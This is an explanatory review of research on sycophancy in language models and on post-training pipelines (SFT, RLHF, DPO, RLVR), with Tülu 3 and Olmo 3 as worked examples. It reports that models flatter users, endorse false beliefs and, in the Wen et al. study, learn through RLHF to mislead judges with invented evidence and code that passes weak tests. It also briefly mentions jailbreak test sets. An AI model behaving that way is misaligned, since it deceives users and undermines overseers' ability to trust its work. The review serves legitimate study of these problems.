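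Sycophancy was common long before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When users asked "Are you sure?" about an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

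"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

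They then tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction. This was a harsh test, because each persuasive answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

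Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) helps explain both results. It proves that, under light optimisation, sycophancy grows if the starting model's answers that endorse false beliefs score higher on average than its other answers. Under stronger optimisation, whether sycophancy grows can also depend on a few very high-scoring answers.

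The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with false beliefs. Suppose it does so in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers 0.1 points higher than the rest. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$, which raises the rate from 20% to 40%. A starting rate of 0.1% would rise to less than 0.3%. A small bias in the labels can therefore greatly increase agreement with false beliefs that the model already agrees with fairly often, while having little effect on those it rarely agrees with.

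*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people don't simply reward flattery. It analyses the Anthropic data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users who compared two models' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the other.

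| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

People's preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The worrying cases are those where the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In these cases, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. How much harm preference data does therefore seems to depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to judge.

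### Wrong answers that look right

Approval can also mislead when judges are trying to find the correct answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

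Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges received a bonus for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes.

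The next table shows the results in percent and the change in approval in percentage points. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before | Judges' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
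| Passage, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the judges wrote.

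When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness, it gave more correct answers and misled judges far less often. The problem therefore lay mainly in the reward, whose flaws the model learned to exploit through reinforcement learning.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because a program supplied the reward by checking whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because it resembled how their judges worked. It correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between judges. The result also illustrates a risk of using a program to check rewards, which are only as good as the checks.

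Three minutes is little time to check a long passage, and more careful judges would probably have caught more errors. But a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may spend even less time on the answer.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few questions on these two subjects have an answer that can be shown to be correct.

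Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, so some almost never did so on this test. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

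These findings are relevant to OpenAI's uncertainty about memory, since a stored profile is one form of memory. However, the profiles and messages were synthetic, so the results show how sensitive the models are, not how often real users receive undeserved agreement. The profile also had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

### Objections to RLHF, and the replies

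Two years before the GPT-4o update, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the case against RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better practice could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if a full solution would need a different method. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. The table lists their main objections.

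| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious judges; careless mistakes; judges who cannot see everything relevant | People cannot judge very difficult work; people can be misled; good feedback is expensive; simple ratings carry little information |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and costly | One score cannot represent a person's values or a diverse society; the model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; optimisation exploits its errors |
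| Optimisation | Unstable training; vulnerability to attacks; biases from the base model; loss of variety | Good behaviour in training may not carry over to use; successful agents have an incentive to seek power |

Comparisons record which answer a judge prefers but not by how much, so they can favour an answer that judges value less on average. Suppose judges always value answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 10, but judges recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. They will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their average valuation of B is 4.

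Choosing judges more carefully and giving them better instructions can help, as the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests, but it helps less when the judges cannot tell which answer is right. An AI system can instead judge answers according to written principles, as Anthropic had one do for harmlessness when training Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the same reward model selected more truthful answers.

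But written principles can encourage flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They used 20 such guides to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% under guides that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% under a neutral one. They ​picked values that were likely to cause trouble, and guides for randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The risk looks real but modest, and a developer can at least read a guide and correct it.

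Casper and colleagues object that AI feedback cannot be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure the AI judge is aligned. This is correct, but human judges need checking too, and a developer can use each kind of judge to check the other.

Over-optimisation of the reward model has several partial remedies. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models, or scoring answers cautiously where the reward model is uncertain, reduced the damage. Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in $k$ equal steps raises true quality by $\beta d \log k$. At a distance of 8 in the earlier example, two steps would raise it from 1.35 to about 3.6. The calculation assumes that the curve stays the same after each replacement, which they did not test.

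None of these remedies corrects a bias that all the labels share. Several reward models trained on the same judgements in favour of flattery will all score flattery highly. To address this, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that changes ordinary RLHF as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. To apply it, a developer has to identify when a user's belief is false, which is hardest on the questions that judges also struggle with.

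The objection about a diverse society is harder to answer, because even separate reward models for different groups don't determine what a single assistant should do when the groups disagree.

The standard protection against over-optimisation is the KL penalty, without which language models often end up producing nonsense. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. True quality depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty didn't improve quality at any given distance. It is therefore useful only if the developer has an independent way to tell when quality has peaked.

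The concern that good behaviour in training may not carry over also applies to supervised training, so it is not a reason to prefer either method. The argument about power-seeking is mostly theoretical. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to steer people away from difficult topics because it scores badly on them.

The most direct response to the GPT-4o incident is to test models for sycophancy before release and be willing to stop a launch. OpenAI promised both, including blocking a launch on qualitative evidence when A/B tests look good. Such tests are feasible, since an automatic grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched experts' verdicts on 92.9% of 99 new examples. But a test can fail on problems its designers didn't have in mind. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged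 model, and found that it did little better than guessing on errors that arose through ordinary RLHF.

### Does supervised training avoid the problem?

SFT trains a model to reproduce reference answers, so it doesn't reward the model for finding new ways to please a judge. But the model still learns whatever flattery, mistakes and prejudices those answers contain. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT contributed to it.

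Demonstrations take more effort to produce than comparisons, and Casper and colleagues note that the quality of demonstrations depends on the skill of the people who write them. People can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have written, but SFT does not use that ability. A very small number of malicious examples can also corrupt instruction tuning.

SFT can create sycophancy even when the examples look harmless. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer answers.

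The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the tuned models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. Fine-tuning two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers left their error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher, which suggests that the warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the harm.

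That fine-tuning used no reward model or human ratings. However, all five models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the warm examples may have brought out a tendency left by earlier preference training. Repeating the experiment on base models would show how much SFT can do by itself.

The two methods are also hard to separate in practice. Developers often generate several answers with a model, keep the ones that people or a reward model rate highest, and use those for SFT. Picking the best of 16 answers moves a model by a KL divergence of about 1.8, by the formula Gao and colleagues use, and training on the selected answers carries over much of that change. SFT therefore protects against over-optimisation only to the extent that its examples were chosen for correctness rather than approval.

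## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which combine the methods

Developers usually apply supervised training and reinforcement learning one after the other, although most studies treat them as rivals. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has documented this sequence unusually well for two families of models, publishing the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2 also trained its own base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

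Both teams began with SFT, continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finished with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer (RLVR).

### The data for each stage

Olmo 3 comes in two main versions. Think writes long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly.

| Stage | Tülu 3, 8 billion | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | Olmo 3 Instruct |
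|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (examples) | 939,344 | 2,253,916 | 2,152,112 |
| DPO (pairs of answers) | 271,409 | 200,000 | 259,922 |
| Reinforcement learning (prompts) | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The SFT stage covers the widest range of skills. Tülu 3's mixture includes 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, about 220,000 synthetic mathematics problems, 111,000 prompts about safety and refusals, and 90,000 examples from the Flan mixture. When Lambert and colleagues left out the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed.

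Both projects built their DPO comparisons without human raters. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The best-rated answer became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, without using a judge. These pipelines therefore show what a model can learn from comparisons, but they are not evidence about human feedback.

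Human taste did affect Olmo 3 in a less formal way. The researchers tried candidate models on a set of questions they call "vibe tests" and almost always preferred the models that gave shorter answers. They accepted lower benchmark scores after DPO to get shorter answers.

Tülu 3's final stage trains on school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Olmo 3's final stage adds programming and general chat, and it is not purely RLVR because another language model scores the chat answers.

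### How DPO follows from the RLHF objective

DPO has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference training, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Without InstructGPT's pretraining term, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

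The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the way round this, which is to solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

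$Z(x)$ is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward model's loss, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

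Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.05. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Later in training, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.025, so the first has doubled and the second has halved. The difference between the logarithms is log 4, or 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.139), or 0.63. The model now favours the preferred answer, but the loss has fallen only slightly, so training continues to raise that answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

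The loss would also be 0.63 if the probabilities had fallen to 0.01 and 0.00625, because only the ratio of the two changes matters. DPO can therefore make both answers less likely, and the loss does not measure which other answers become more likely instead. Ordinary RLHF scores new answers throughout training, so it can penalise bad ones as they appear.

### DPO compared with PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported that it did as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. The paper left open how well DPO would generalise to unfamiliar inputs compared with training that uses an explicit reward model.

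PPO is hard to compare fairly with DPO because it has more parts that can go wrong. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on a wide variety of datasets and tests, and varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. Lambert and colleagues cite it for the point that a reward model that scores well on reward-model benchmarks does not necessarily lead to a better language model.

Lambert and colleagues ran their own comparison of DPO and PPO on an early Tülu 3 model with an average score of 55.7. Standard DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and PPO lowered it to 54.5 or 55.5, depending on the KL penalty. A variant of DPO that divides each logarithm by the length of the answer, to reduce the bias towards long answers, scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on its settings, which mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

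In a later test that used the same prompts for both methods, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought PPO might improve with more work. Its main reason for choosing DPO was therefore that DPO needed less compute.

### Rewards from a program

In Tülu 3's RLVR stage, the program gives a correct answer 10 points and any other answer none, and the KL penalty still applies.

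For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of photosynthesis in at most 50 words. The program counts the words, so a 48-word answer earns the reward and a 53-word answer does not, even if it is better. A one-word answer would also earn the reward, because the program checks only the constraint. The model has to learn to write useful answers from the rest of its training.

Olmo 3 uses a form of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. If one answer in four meets the limit, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Training makes the successful answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero, so Ettinger and colleagues discard the group.

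A checkable reward does not prevent over-optimisation. Some versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reached 89.4% on school mathematics, above the final model's 87.6%, but tended to do worse on other tests. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model only on prompts with constraints, it followed constraints better but gave worse chat answers. Mixing in other kinds of task largely prevented the decline in chat quality. They also removed the KL penalty and saw no instability in training.

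Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, because the model must generate many answers. Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training, and generating them took about five times as much computing capacity as updating the 32-billion-parameter model. All of that model's post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 days for pretraining.

### Tülu 3 after each stage

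The table gives the scores of two sizes of Tülu 3. IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. The safety score is an average over six tests.

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, after DPO | 8B, after RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, after DPO | 70B, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
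| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO brought most of the improvement, especially in chat. RLVR raised the smaller model's scores by a few points on the three tests it targeted, but added very little to the larger model's. The scores start with the SFT model, so they don't show how much SFT improved the base model.

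Small score differences between the larger models mean little. When Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. They then applied DPO to the best of the three, which raised its average to 76.2.

The gains in mathematics also carried over poorly to a test that the team had not used during development. From SFT to the final model, the 8-billion-parameter version gained 12 points on MATH but only 3 on DeepMind Mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 9 points on MATH and 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to write in LaTeX, the notation that MATH often requires, which interfered with their reasoning and with the scoring on the other test.

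Safety fell at both later stages, mostly on prompts designed to trick the model into helping. On one such set, Do Anything Now, the smaller model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its score fell only from 98.4 to 94.7. On XSTest, where more than half the prompts look dangerous but are harmless, it rose from 90.4 to 93.3. One possible reason for the declines is that GPT-4o rated the DPO answers for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

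For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR, which used only MATH problems for this model, then raised the score to 67.3.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning had much larger effects. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models. The last column is Olmo 3.1 Think, for which the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. PopQA tests recall of little-known facts, AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFBench tests whether a model follows constraints that differ from IFEval's.

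| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, after RL | Think, SFT | Think, after DPO | Think, after RL | Think, after longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
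| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the Instruct model's AIME score but lowered its chat score by 10 points. The longer run erased all of the Think model's chat gains from DPO. Both models also lost most or all of their DPO gains on PopQA. These losses came even though the reinforcement learning data included general chat.

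DPO lowered the Think model's scores on both tests of how well it follows constraints. The 7-billion-parameter Think model showed the same pattern, with its IFEval score falling from 77.9 to 75.9 and then rising to 88.2, so the result is probably not due to chance.

During reinforcement learning, safety rose by 18 points in the Think model, mostly in the longer run, but fell slightly in Tülu 3. The drop in Tülu 3 therefore seems to come from its particular data or starting point, not from checkable rewards in general.

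### Do models follow constraints they have not practised?

IFEval has about 540 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a length limit or a required format. Developers can easily generate training prompts with the same types of constraint, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. A high score may therefore reflect training on those constraints rather than a general ability to follow precise instructions.

Lambert and colleagues checked this with 52 other constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 83.2 on IFEval and 27.8 on the new test. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1, which is the same size, scored 88.0 and 34.5. Both models may have scored lower on the new test partly because its constraints are harder.

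An experiment with the training data gives better evidence of overfitting. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model without its synthetic data for specific skills, which included 30,000 prompts with IFEval's constraint types. Without that data, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on the new constraints barely changed, at 18.0 compared with 17.6 for the model trained on all the data.

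*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to test this more widely. The benchmark has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). The IFBench study concludes that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and that the benchmark remains difficult even after targeted training. It also acknowledges that some of the benchmark's constraints are contrived and many constraints in real requests are not easy to check with a program.

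The Olmo 3 results are more encouraging. Its reinforcement learning prompts combined up to five constraints, drawn from IFEval and a separate training set by IFBench's developers. On IFBench, which Ettinger and colleagues treat as an unseen benchmark, the Think model's score rose from 34.4 to 68.1 over the full run. Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model, scored 86.5 on IFEval but only 37.3 on IFBench.

Practice can therefore carry over to new constraints, at least with varied prompts and long training. It carried over much less in the Instruct model, which gained 3.4 points from reinforcement learning. The Think model may have benefited from checking a draft in its written reasoning, or from more training.

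### Why the order of stages matters

An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues with the 7-billion-parameter Think model shows that the change at each stage does not measure the value of that stage's method. They applied 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning either directly after SFT or after SFT and DPO.

| Training | Average of ten tests | BBH (reasoning) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
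| SFT | 70.1 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 83.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 83.2 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 86.8 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On average, RLVR added 1.8 points after SFT and 1.4 after DPO. On individual tests, the effect sometimes changed direction. RLVR lowered the BBH score by 0.9 points after SFT but raised it by 3.1 after DPO, while it raised the programming score by 2.9 points after SFT but lowered it by 1.7 after DPO. These figures come from single runs, but the differences are several times larger than the usual variation between repeated evaluations on these two tests.

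The effect of SFT also depends on the model's earlier training. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an SFT model further, with supervised learning on the preferred answers from the DPO data, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. They suggest that the preferred answers were no better than what the model had already learned to imitate, so only the contrast with worse answers was still useful. A less trained model might well have gained from imitating the preferred answers.

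A stage can also have benefits that show up only later. Limiting the length of answers in the DPO data lowered the Instruct model's scores right after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

Ai2 also released RL-Zero models, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares six of them with the Think and Instruct models. The RL-Zero models come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, but the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on instructions and written reasoning during midtraining.

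### Later releases and undisclosed recipes

In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Ai2's news from August to November 2026 includes new training software but no new Olmo language model.

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 8B, a model from another developer that was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. It has public checkpoints after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Comparing it with Olmo 3 would not isolate the effect of the order, because the base models and data also differ.

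Far less is public about the leading commercial models. In November 2024, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data, according to Lambert and colleagues. Companies that publish a model's weights may still withhold its earlier versions. Alibaba, for example, has not released the base model of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot measure what its post-training added.

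Companies publish some details, but neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor Anthropic's 2026 experiments on older Claude models shows how much SFT and human feedback each contribute to today's leading models.
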